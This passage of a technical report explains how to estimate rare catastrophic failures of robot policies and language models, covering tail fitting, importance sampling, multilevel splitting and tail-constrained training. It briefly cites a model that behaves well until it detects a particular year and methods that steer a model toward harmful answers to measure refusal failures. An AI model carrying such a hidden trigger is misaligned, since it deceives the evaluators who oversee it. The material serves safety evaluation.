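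Rare events remain hard to count even under realistic conditions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that deployment simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. By the rule of three, 1.3 million independent conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of up to 2.3 failures per million, or 2,300 in a billion conversations.

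### Predicting episodes left out of the fit

An evaluator can test the extrapolation by fitting the tail to some of the test episodes and predicting the others. In the running example, the evaluator could fit the tail to 1,000 episodes and predict how many of the other 1,000 have a cost above 200. If the original curve is right, the expected number is 1.9 and the chance of five or more is only 4%, so five would be a warning.

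But this check is weak. If costs above 200 were twice as common as the fit predicted, the second half would contain five or more of them only about 31% of the time. The check also extrapolates much less far than the return period estimate does. The estimated return period of 18,800 episodes is more than nine times the length of the test, so a check on the same scale would have to predict about 1,800 episodes from 200, with only ten excesses to fit. Repeating the split many times makes the result depend less on any one split, but it adds no new episodes.

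How the evaluator splits the data also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that a forecast from 30% of a set of harmful queries closely matched the risk in the other 70%. The set contained 309 questions with 25 paraphrases of each. If all 7,725 queries were split at random, almost every question would have paraphrases on both sides, so the check would show little about how well the forecast works for a new kind of question.

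Leaving a whole kind of episode out of the fit is a harder and more informative check. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts from only the mildest family of prompts and tested them on the other families. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. A robot's evaluator could fit the tail to results from open floors and predict the results on cluttered ones. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the fit on untested kinds of floor.

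None of these splits can detect the rings when all 2,000 episodes lack them, because the mode is then missing from both sides.

### Fitting each type of layout separately

Pooling different types of layout can produce a tail that none of them has. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes the same effect in computer hard drives. If several drive models each have a constant but different failure rate, the weaker ones fail first, so the failure rate of the whole fleet falls with age, as if new drives were more likely to fail.

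Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 test layouts are cluttered and the rest are open. The open layouts produce 90 of the 100 excesses over 60, and the cluttered ones produce the other ten. Both types have exponential tails, with a mean excess of 30 for the open layouts and 105 for the cluttered ones. The pooled excesses have almost the same mean and standard deviation as before, and the moment formulas give a shape of 0.21, although neither type has a heavy tail.

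If deployment has the same mixture of layouts as the test, pooling does little harm. The pooled fit gives a return period of about 17,000 episodes for costs above 500, while separate fits give about 13,000. But the separate fits show that nearly all the danger is on cluttered floors, where the return period is about 1,300 episodes, compared with 47 million on open ones. If half the floors in deployment were cluttered, the overall return period would be about 2,600 episodes, which the pooled fit could not have shown.

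This estimate is less precise because the mean excess on cluttered floors comes from only ten episodes, which gives it a standard error of 33. Changing that mean by one standard error in either direction moves the return period on those floors from 1,300 episodes to about 480 or 9,200. Estimating the tail's shape, rather than assuming it is exponential, would widen that range. The evaluator could instead run more episodes on cluttered floors and weight the results by how common those floors are.

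Separate fits cannot reveal types that the evaluator has not thought to label or that the simulator never produces. They also cannot separate dangers that are present in every layout. The hard-drive study distinguishes a mixture, in which each drive belongs to one group, from competing risks, in which every drive faces several failure mechanisms at once. A robot that can get stuck in a patch or lose track of its position faces competing risks on every floor. Separating these risks requires finding out what went wrong in each episode.

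### Reading the worst episodes

The evaluator can replay the 20 episodes with the highest costs and note what caused each high cost. If the robot was stuck between two patches in all 20, a single curve for the tail is at least plausible. If it was stuck in 17 and had lost track of its position in the other three, costs from the second cause may have a different tail and need their own analysis.

Knowing the cause also helps to judge whether the curve can continue to higher costs. If the robot has a rule that makes it reverse out of a patch after 300 steps, being stuck once cannot produce a cost of 500, even if the curve predicts it. According to *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020), a study of product failures, extrapolated predictions can depend strongly on the choice of distribution. It recommends choosing a distribution based on how the failure happens or, if that isn't known,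 comparing the predictions of several.

Even if 20 episodes all have the same cause, another cause could still account for up to 14% of episodes at that level of severity, by the counting method. The rings would account for about 2% of those episodes, but they cause 79% of the episodes that cost more than 500.

The Good-Turing method roughly estimates how often new causes will appear by dividing the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of episodes. If the evaluator sorted the 100 episodes above 60 by cause and found three causes that each occurred once, the estimated chance that the next episode would cost more than 60 for a new reason would be 3/2,000, or about one in 670. The estimate does not measure how severe the new failures would be. It would also be zero if every cause occurred at least twice, even if one layout in 5,000 contained a ring.

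An evaluator would need to run about 15,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one ring. An evaluator who cannot run that many has to search for dangerous layouts deliberately.

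## Steering tests towards failures

If the simulator lets evaluators choose the layouts, they can test mostly on ones where the policy is likely to fail, then correct the result for over-representing those layouts. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of layout x in deployment and f(x) the probability that the policy fails on it. The overall failure probability is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all layouts. The evaluator draws the test layouts from a different distribution, q, known as the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

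Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x) ÷ q(x)) × f(x)

The right side is an average over layouts from q, in which each failure has a weight of p(x) ÷ q(x). If cᵢ is 1 when episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n episodes is:

(1/n) × Σ (p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)) × cᵢ, summing over i from 1 to n

Averaged over many tests, this equals the true failure probability, as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every layout where the policy can fail.

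Suppose that 1% of floors are cluttered and the rest are open. The policy fails on 5% of cluttered floors and never on open ones, so its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A random test of 2,000 episodes has a 37% chance of no failures. If the evaluator clutters half of the test floors, the test should include about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0005. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and a random test would need about 100,000 episodes to match that precision.

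### A confident underestimate

Now suppose the policy also fails on one open floor in 2,000. Open floors are so common that this roughly doubles the failure probability, to 0.000995. The evaluator doesn't know about these failures and, hoping to see as many failures as possible, makes 95% of the test floors cluttered.

The test has about 1,900 cluttered floors, which produce 95 failures, and 100 open floors. There is a 95% chance that none of the open floors produces a failure. In that case the estimate is about 0.0005, with a 95% interval from 0.0004 to 0.0006. The true value is almost twice the estimate and far outside the interval, yet nothing in the data looks wrong. In most of the remaining tests, one open floor produces a failure with a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.05 = 19.8, and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, ten times the true value. These rare high estimates make the average correct even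 though almost every test underestimates the true value.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that the usual diagnostics may miss it when the system under test is a black box.

Counting failures separately for each type of floor would reveal the weakness. After no failures on 100 open floors, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the policy fails on at most 3% of open floors in general. The steered test gives a precise estimate for cluttered floors but only a loose upper bound for the open floors that make up the other 99%.

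*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) builds guarantees for weighted estimates from inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which depend on the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 19.8 and 2,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.54 to the estimate, making the bound useless. Drawing half of the test layouts at random, as in deployment, keeps every weight at or below 2 and reduces the addition to 0.055. That is still far above the bound of 0.0015 from a random test of the same length with no failures.

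### Learning from weaker agents

The founding study in reinforcement learning, DeepMind's *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), tested agents on two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the shape of the track varied and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other task, the agent had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joint movements standing. The starting posture varied and a fall counted as a failure.

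After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A random test as long as the training run could therefore have missed every failure. The agent's own failures were also too few for Uesato and colleagues to learn easily where it failed.

Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training run had already recorded these falls. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. The predictor can be useful even if it is badly wrong about how often the final agent fails. If it overestimates every failure probability by a factor of 100, it still ranks the starting conditions correctly, and the factor cancels out of the weights.

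To search for failures, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at random, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection.

The estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x). The formula has a square root because the starting conditions don't fully determine the outcome. In the example with failures on both kinds of floor, this formula would make only 9% of the test floors cluttered. Even this ideal proposal would reduce the number of episodes needed by only about 40%, because half of the failures are on ordinary floors that are hard to tell apart.

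The median results over five agents for search, and the episodes needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests, were:

| Task | Find one failure, random | Find one failure, guided | Estimate the rate, random | Estimate the rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

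Uesato and colleagues report that steering typically reduced the effort of finding a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Steering reduced the effort of estimating the failure rate by smaller factors, 14 and 34, because the search needs only one failure while an accurate estimate has to cover every common way of failing.

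The predictor also helped choose between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in a long random test, so the test could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

This approach depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar ways. Suppose a robot learned late in training to cut between patches at high speed. Its slower early versions would have had no trouble there, so the predictor would rate those layouts as safe and the test would rarely include them, even if the final robot sometimes failed on them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated failure rate would then usually be too low. They know the estimate was accurate on their two tasks because they also ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, a check that few evaluators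 could run.

They suggest running a random test of equal length alongside the guided one, and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) takes another approach to stand-in agents that fail differently from the agent under test. It updates the stand-in with results from that agent, and this method found failures more efficiently than conventional methods of its kind.

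### Proposals that adapt during the test

Later researchers returned to the cross-entropy method, an older technique in which the evaluator runs a batch of episodes, keeps those with the highest severity scores, adjusts the proposal distribution to make similar episodes more common, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues had rejected it because their failures were yes-or-no events, so the method could not have ranked the episodes in a batch without failures.

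*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to sequences of decisions, so the proposal can change what happens throughout an episode, not just how it starts. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) similarly trains an adversary to control the environment, and its method needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than earlier ones. Bai and colleagues review the field in *Black-box rare-event simulation for safety testing of AI agents* (2025), which Schwarzer and Niekum cite among the work on importance sampling.

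### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches rare failures in stages. It relies on the fact that a small probability is the product of several larger ones. If the tail fitted to the running example is right, then:

P(C > 500) = P(C > 60) × P(C > 148, given C > 60) × P(C > 287, given C > 148) × P(C > 500, given C > 287)

= 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.106 = 0.000053

Each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. The difficulty is to obtain typical episodes above 60, then above 148, and so on. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the adaptive version of the method, which chooses the levels as it goes. For the robot, the evaluator would:

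1. run the policy on 1,000 random layouts and set the first level at the cost that the worst 5% exceed, which is about 60;
2. discard the other 950 layouts and copy the 50 survivors until there are 1,000 layouts again;
3. make a small random change to each copy, such as moving one patch, run the policy again, and undo the change if the cost is no longer above the level;
4. repeat step 3 until the copies differ from one another;
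5. set the next level at the cost that the worst 10% of the new layouts exceed, and continue from step 2 until that level would be above 500;
6. multiply the fractions together, ending with the fraction of the last set that costs more than 500.

If some layouts are naturally more common than others, the rule for keeping a change must also account for that. When events after the reset are also random, the evaluator can instead save the simulator's state when the cost passes a set level and continue from there several times with fresh randomness.

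With five changes per copy, the whole procedure would take about 16,000 episodes, and the last set would contain about 106 catastrophic layouts. A random test of that length would include fewer than one on average. If the layouts in each set were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of 21%, and a random test would need more than 400,000 episodes to match it. The real error is larger because many of the copies descend from the same few survivors.

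Splitting can miss the rings of radiation patches too. The first 1,000 layouts have an 82% chance of including no ring, and moving one patch at a time is unlikely to build one if half a ring is no more dangerous than an ordinary layout. The procedure would then converge on 0.000053, about a fifth of the true probability. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Dorman and colleagues' method, which explores a language model's possible outputs by making small changes to the text. In their comparison, the method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

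Splitting also needs a graded score of how close an episode is to failure. Driving has natural scores, such as the time to collision, which *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) used when it tested a driving policy with methods including splitting and the cross-entropy method. Many failures, such as an AI agent deleting an important database, have no such score. The ideal score would be the probability that the episode will eventually fail, given what has happened so far. But Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of the episode, this is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate.

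Language-model failures have no natural score, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from data. The choice of score can greatly affect the results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a method related to splitting and takes its score from the model's internal activations. Across nine versions of the method, the average estimates differed by a factor of 2.5, but their reported spread differed by a factor of more than 20.

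### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful requests of the kind they were trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times.

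To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the study uses an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. It calculates the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. The altered model gives harmful answers more often, so the study weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

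This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models compound. A 5% difference in the same direction at each of 200 tokens would throw the weight off by a factor of about 17,000. The study keeps the weights stable by blending the altered model's probabilities with the original's and by switching back to the original model partway through the answer.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The study reports that 500 samples are enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, where 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. However, the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer at that rate, and the comparison excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answers. The evidence is therefore strongest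 for more common failures. The smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, are unconfirmed, and under-coverage could also produce such low values. A reworded version of the same request had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000.

Yang and colleagues provide a better check on very rare events. They tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish separately, some as rare as one in a billion. The method retrains a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, and it needs no examples of the event to start. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the copy.

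The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The events were also chosen for being easy to verify, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a complex harm.

Both methods need access to the model's weights, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* requires only sending prompts and reading responses. Like splitting, it works through increasingly severe events, and it also gives example prompts and responses at each level of severity.

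### Steering compared with tail fitting

| | Tail fitting | Importance sampling | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A graded score | Control over the conditions and knowledge of how common they are | A graded score and a simulator that can rerun altered conditions |
| Catastrophic episodes in the test | None needed | Many | Many |
| Misses | Failure modes absent from the test | Failures that the proposal makes rare | Failure modes with no gradual path from common episodes |

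Tail fitting is often the only option for a robot already in use, because its owner has a log of past episodes but can't choose the floors it will run on. With a simulator, steering lets testers observe catastrophic episodes instead of inferring them from milder ones. It doesn't require access to the policy's code. The method in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) only needs to set the simulation's conditions and observe the outcome, so a supplier can keep its driving policy confidential.

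Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes experiments on very small language models in which importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal values. Hilton still considers methods that analyse a model's internal workings more promising in the long run, and gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A search that never tries that date would not find the failure, and a graded score need not rise as the search gets closer to it.

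Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. The steered test of cluttered floors would have destroyed about 50 robots if it had been run on hardware instead of in a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) gives the danger of real-world testing as a reason to use simulation during development. The same concern applies to an AI agent with access to real files or payments, so an evaluator should steer it towards failure only in an isolated copy of its environment.

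### Combining the two

An evaluator who wants to run fewer catastrophic episodes can steer tests part of the way towards failure and extrapolate from there. In the splitting example, the evaluator could stop with the set of layouts that cost more than 148 and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts above 148. About one in 94 of those layouts would cost more than 500, compared with one in nine in the last set. The fit would have to extend to an event 94 times rarer than exceeding its threshold, instead of 940 times rarer as in the original fit. But the copied layouts are related, so the usual error bars for the fit would be too narrow.

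Steering can also add data where there is too little for a tail fit. In the earlier example with 200 cluttered floors out of 2,000, an error of one standard error in the mean excess could put the return period on those floors between 480 and 9,200 episodes. If half of the 2,000 floors were cluttered, the fit would have about 50 excesses from them instead of ten, and the range would narrow to about 790 to 2,600 episodes.

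*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability that a request produces any harmful response. Jones and colleagues had scored requests by the probability of one particular harmful response, because estimating the broader probability by ordinary sampling took too much computation. The study uses the broader scores to forecast the chance that at least one request in a new batch will have a probability of a harmful response above a given threshold.

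For the robot, the most valuable combination would be to search for new failure modes and add their probabilities to the one from the tail fit. Suppose a guided search finds a ring. The evaluator can then generate a million random layouts and count the rings, which takes little compute because the policy doesn't have to run. There should be about 200, or about 1 in 5,000 layouts. If the policy fails on all of them, adding this frequency to the probability from the tail fit lowers the estimated return period to the true value of about 3,950 episodes.

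## Lowering the tail and testing again

With the rings included, the example policy destroys a robot about every eight days. If that is too often, the owner has to retrain the policy or choose another. The simplest remedy is a stricter budget on the mean, which worked for some of the running robots described earlier but not for the navigating ones. Other training methods target the tail directly, but most of the evidence for them concerns average cost, and some stop acting on the tail once the mean is within budget.

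### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a tail fit inside the training loop. Their algorithm, EVO, extends constrained policy optimization (CPO) by adding a safety margin to the mean cost before comparing it with the budget. In each round of training, EVO:

1. runs the current policy and records the costs;
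2. takes the mean cost as the threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses above it, with extra samples from earlier policies;
3. uses the fit to calculate a higher quantile of cost, the "risk boundary";
4. gives stored samples with extreme costs or rewards a higher chance of being replayed;
5. updates the policy to raise the return while keeping the risk boundary within budget.

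If m is the mean cost, n the number of samples and k the number above the mean, the constraint is:

m + (σ/ξ) × ((1 − νn/k)^(−ξ) − 1) ≤ d

ν sets how far into the tail the constraint reaches. Suppose that 30 of 100 episodes cost more than the mean of 12, and that the fit gives a scale of 15 and a shape of 0.2. With ν = 0.2, the risk boundary is the 0.9 quantile of cost. The margin above the mean is 18, which puts the boundary at 30. The policy therefore breaks a budget of 25, although its mean cost is less than half that.

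However, EVO adjusts ν during training. It raises ν when the mean is over budget and lowers it, possibly to zero, when the mean is under budget. In the example, the mean is under budget, so ν would fall. At ν = 0.1, the boundary would be 18, and the same policy would satisfy the constraint. At ν = 0, the margin disappears, leaving only the ordinary constraint on the mean. EVO therefore constrains the tail least when the mean looks acceptable.

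Gao and colleagues compared EVO with CPO and three other methods on eight tasks, with a budget of 25 and six training runs per method. EVO's average cost quickly came within budget on the navigation tasks and stayed there, with returns similar to CPO's. Their summary score divides the average return during training by the share of training episodes that violated the constraint, plus a small constant. EVO had the best score on seven of the eight tasks, with a large lead on PointGoal1 (0.275, against 0.192 for the next best) and a tiny one on HalfCheetah (0.233 against 0.231).

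These results are good evidence of safer training, but they provide little evidence about rare severe violations. By "zero constraint violations", Gao and colleagues mean that the average cost stayed within budget, and their theorem's guarantee also covers only the expected cost. The summary score treats an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 900. Gao and colleagues did not test how often the final policies have very high costs.

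### Two doubtful choices

The theorem behind the generalized Pareto distribution applies to high thresholds, and the mean is a low one. If episode costs were normally distributed and the threshold were the mean, the moment formulas given earlier would produce a shape of −0.38, and the fitted tail would end 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. About one episode in 570 would exceed that level, but the fit would assign such episodes zero probability.

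A low threshold leaves more data for the fit. This matters for EVO because its main experiments fit the distribution to only 20 samples. If the true shape parameter were 0.2, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.27, larger than the parameter itself. Gao and colleagues show that the generalized Pareto distribution matched their training data better than a normal distribution did, but they acknowledge that it can fit poorly when extreme costs are not clearly separate from ordinary ones.

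On one task, EVO worked well with as few as ten samples, which suggests that it benefits more from having some margin than from estimating the tail accurately. However, when Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted margin with a constant quantile constraint, the policy stayed safe but earned less reward. A margin that adapts during training therefore does seem to help.

EVO's method of reusing samples from earlier policies is also doubtful. Importance sampling would leave each cost unchanged and weight the sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. EVO's published formula instead multiplies the cost itself by this ratio, which gives the correct mean but changes the distribution of costs.

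For example, suppose the old policy incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest, while the new policy incurs that cost in only 5%. The ratio for the costly episodes is 0.5. Correct weighting would count each of them as half an episode with a cost of 100, while EVO's formula counts each as a whole episode with a cost of 50. Both give a mean of 5, but the new policy's true chance of a cost above 60 is 5%, and in the altered data it is zero. If the new policy were instead twice as likely as the old one to have a costly episode, the formula would produce costs of 200, which neither policy ever incurs.

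Gao and colleagues found that the fit varied more when they left out the old samples. This shows that the old samples make the estimate steadier, but it can still be wrong. Weighting the samples properly would also be difficult, because the ratios compound over up to 1,000 steps, as they do over the tokens of a language model's answer.

### Tail fits in critics and policy gradients

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future return from each state and action. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns. It replaces the worst 4% of that distribution with a generalized Pareto tail, whose scale and shape depend on the state and action, and trains the policy to improve its CVaR. A threshold there is much more defensible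 than one at the mean. But the excesses used to fit the tail are the critic's own predictions, so the fit can smooth the critic's estimate of the tail without correcting it.

In the paper's HalfCheetah test, each step above a speed limit carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 50. The paper's policies broke the limit in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three rival methods, and their returns were nearly as high as the best of the three. On Hopper and Walker2d, the paper's policies also broke the limits least often but had the lowest returns.

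The penalties in this study were rare only when counted per step. A robot that spent 100 steps above the limit would have a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty, so the training data contained plenty of examples. The results come from five trained agents with one test episode each, which is too few episodes to measure an event that happens once in 1,000.

Both this study and EVO's include a proof that the tail model estimates extreme quantiles with less variance than quantile regression, the usual method. The proofs use the variance formula for an ordinary sample quantile and treat the threshold as known exactly. The reduction in variance comes from assuming the threshold is known, so the proofs do not measure the benefit of fitting a curve.

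The policy gradient of Davar and colleagues applies the tail fit to simulated total costs instead of a critic's predictions. In one experiment, each estimate of CVaR at 0.002 used 2,000 simulated costs. A sample average would have used only the four highest, whereas the tail fit could use hundreds. Training with the tail fit approached the best policy faster than training with the sample average, and its advantage was larger when the tail was heavier. The costs in this experiment followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the ideal case for the tail fit. The tail fit also did better in a more realistic problem, hedging a financial option, but neither method converged on the best policy.

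Pérez Mendoza and Godin, who extended the method to neural networks, ran by far the largest test of these studies. Their tail-fit policy did better than the sample-average policy on extreme paths, but the two hardly differed on 100,000 ordinary paths, where the highest losses were 48.8 with the tail fit and 50.1 with sample averages. In a separate comparison over four training runs, CVaR at 0.001 fell faster with the tail fit for about the first 15 passes through the data, but both methods ended at about the same level. The evidence is therefore stronger for steadier training than for lower overall tail risk.

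### Constraining CVaR

A simpler approach keeps the Lagrange multiplier but updates it with CVaR instead of the mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) calculates CVaR from the actual costs of recent episodes. An earlier method, WCSAC, uses the critic's estimate, so its penalty can be too small if the critic underestimates the tail.

How much this helps depends on the fraction of episodes that CVaR averages. Keswani and colleagues used the worst half. For the policy that costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, CVaR over the worst half is 20. This is within a budget of 25, so the multiplier would fall even though CVaR over the worst tenth is 100. Keswani and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a policy that meets the constraint can exceed the budget, assuming the worst episodes follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If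 the tail is exponential and CVaR averages the worst half of episodes, this limit is 18%.

The method had the lowest mean cost, or tied for it, on seven of ten tasks, based on five training runs with 30 test episodes each. Mean costs don't show what happened to the tail.

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first minimises the probability of being unsafe, then maximises the return among the safest policies. This suits a robot whose failures are all equally bad, but the probability of being unsafe does not distinguish mild violations from severe ones.

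### A CVaR based on one episode

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) reports tail costs for its final policies. It trains five critics on different random selections of the data and penalises actions on which the critics disagree about future cost. Disagreement can reveal situations that the training data cover poorly. When Hou and colleagues deliberately removed part of the data, the critics disagreed more about the missing region.

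BCPPO has the same weakness as EVO. The multiplier for mean cost also scales its disagreement penalty, so the penalty has no effect when the multiplier is zero. On the Ant task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of the recorded updates. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts no separate pressure on the tail while mean cost is within budget.

They trained 175 policies, running each of seven methods five times on each of five tasks. No rival had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. However, in 17 of the 30 comparisons, BCPPO was better on one measure and worse on the other. The 95% intervals, which were not corrected for multiple comparisons, favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three.

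The study tested each policy for 20 episodes and reports the average cost of the worst 5%. Five percent of 20 is one, so the reported CVaR is the highest cost in the test, as Hou and colleagues point out. That makes it unreliable. In the running example, if the tail fitted earlier is right, CVaR at 0.05 is about 98, but the highest of 20 costs would be below 98 in 72% of tests and below 60 in 36%. The chance that the test includes a cost above 500 is about one in 940. Averaging over five policies reduces the noise but not the bias, because the highest of 20 costs underestimates this CVaR on average for any distribution.

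In the study, 18 of the 175 policies met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR. With 20 episodes, this means at least one episode per policy went over budget. This confirms that the mean can hide bad episodes, but it doesn't show that they were catastrophic.

### The best of twenty policies

Each of these methods usually produces several candidate policies from different training runs or settings. The one with the best results has probably been lucky, and luck can have a large effect on a tail estimate.

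Suppose an evaluator tests twenty policies on 2,000 episodes each, with different layouts for each policy. Unknown to the evaluator, all twenty have exactly the tail fitted in the running example, with no rings, so their true return period for costs above 500 is 18,800 episodes. The natural logarithm of each estimate has a standard error of 1.56. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of twenty is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, which multiplies the return period by about 18. The typical results are:

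| | One policy | Best of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return period | 18,800 episodes | 350,000 episodes |
| 95% lower limit | 1,400 episodes | 27,000 episodes |
| Chance that the lower limit is above the true value | 5% | 64% |

The winner's lower limit, meant to be cautious, is typically higher than the true return period. At 500 episodes a day, the owner would expect to lose at most one robot every 54 days on average, but would actually lose one every 38. If all the policies had faced the same layouts, they would have shared some of their errors and the effect would have been smaller.

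Choosing the best result is still worthwhile when the policies really differ. Suppose the logarithms of their true return periods have a standard deviation of 1, so that a policy one standard deviation above average has a return period 2.7 times as long as a typical one's. The winner's estimated return period would then typically be about 32 times a typical policy's true return period, but its own true return period would be only about 2.7 times as long, so most of its apparent advantage would be luck.

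Counting failures does not avoid the problem. A policy that fails on average once in 500 episodes has a 1.8% chance of completing 2,000 episodes without a failure. If an evaluator tests twenty such policies, there is a 31% chance that at least one does, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that that policy's return period is at least 668 episodes.

### A fresh test

The simplest remedy, as described earlier, is to run a second test on new episodes and base the safety claim only on its results. In the example, this adds 2,000 episodes to the 40,000 already run. The second test's estimate would typically be back near 18,800, and its lower limit near 1,400. The evaluator could instead apply a Bonferroni correction to the twenty original tests, using 99.75% confidence for each. For a test with no failures, the correction would reduce the lower limit based on counting failures to 334 episodes,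 whereas a second test with no failures would restore it to 668.

If a tail estimate is used in training, the final policy needs a new test, because the last estimate before training stops describes the policy before its final update. Running new episodes at every update limits the effect of luck but does not remove errors in the tail model. If a fit underestimates certain kinds of tail, training will favour policies with those tails, because they appear safer than they are. The final test should therefore include a direct count of failures as well as a tail fit.

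A repaired policy also needs to be tested on new episodes. Suppose the owner adds the ring layouts to the training data and the policy learns to escape from them. It might succeed on those rings only because it has memorised them, so the evaluator should generate others. Retraining can also create new failure modes that a test on rings alone would miss, so the new policy needs a full random test too.

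If the policy fails the second test, the owner may retrain it and try again, but each new test is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck. A policy with a 5% chance of doing so on each test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. One solution is to halve the permitted error each time, allowing 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To show that failures occur less than once in 10,000 episodes, the first test would then need about 36,900 episodes without a failure, instead of 30,000. Each later test would need about 6,900 more than the one before.

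## From a return period to a decision to deploy

To decide whether to deploy the robot, its owner needs to know how many robots the policy is likely to destroy over the planned period of use, and whether that number is acceptable. The owner can estimate the number from the return period and the number of episodes, but whether it is acceptable also depends on how much harm each loss does.

### The chance of at least one loss

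As shown earlier, the chance of at least one exceedance in m independent episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the exceedance probability. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. With T = 1/p as the return period, this gives:

P(at least one in m episodes) ≈ 1 − e^(−m/T)

If the deployment is as long as the return period, m/T is 1 and the chance of at least one event is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, however rare the event is. The chance is below 100% because deployments of that length average one event each, and some have several, so others must have none.

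For 10,000 deployed episodes, or 20 days of use, the figures for the running example are:

| Evidence | Return period | Expected losses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fit, estimate | 18,800 episodes | 0.53 | 41% |
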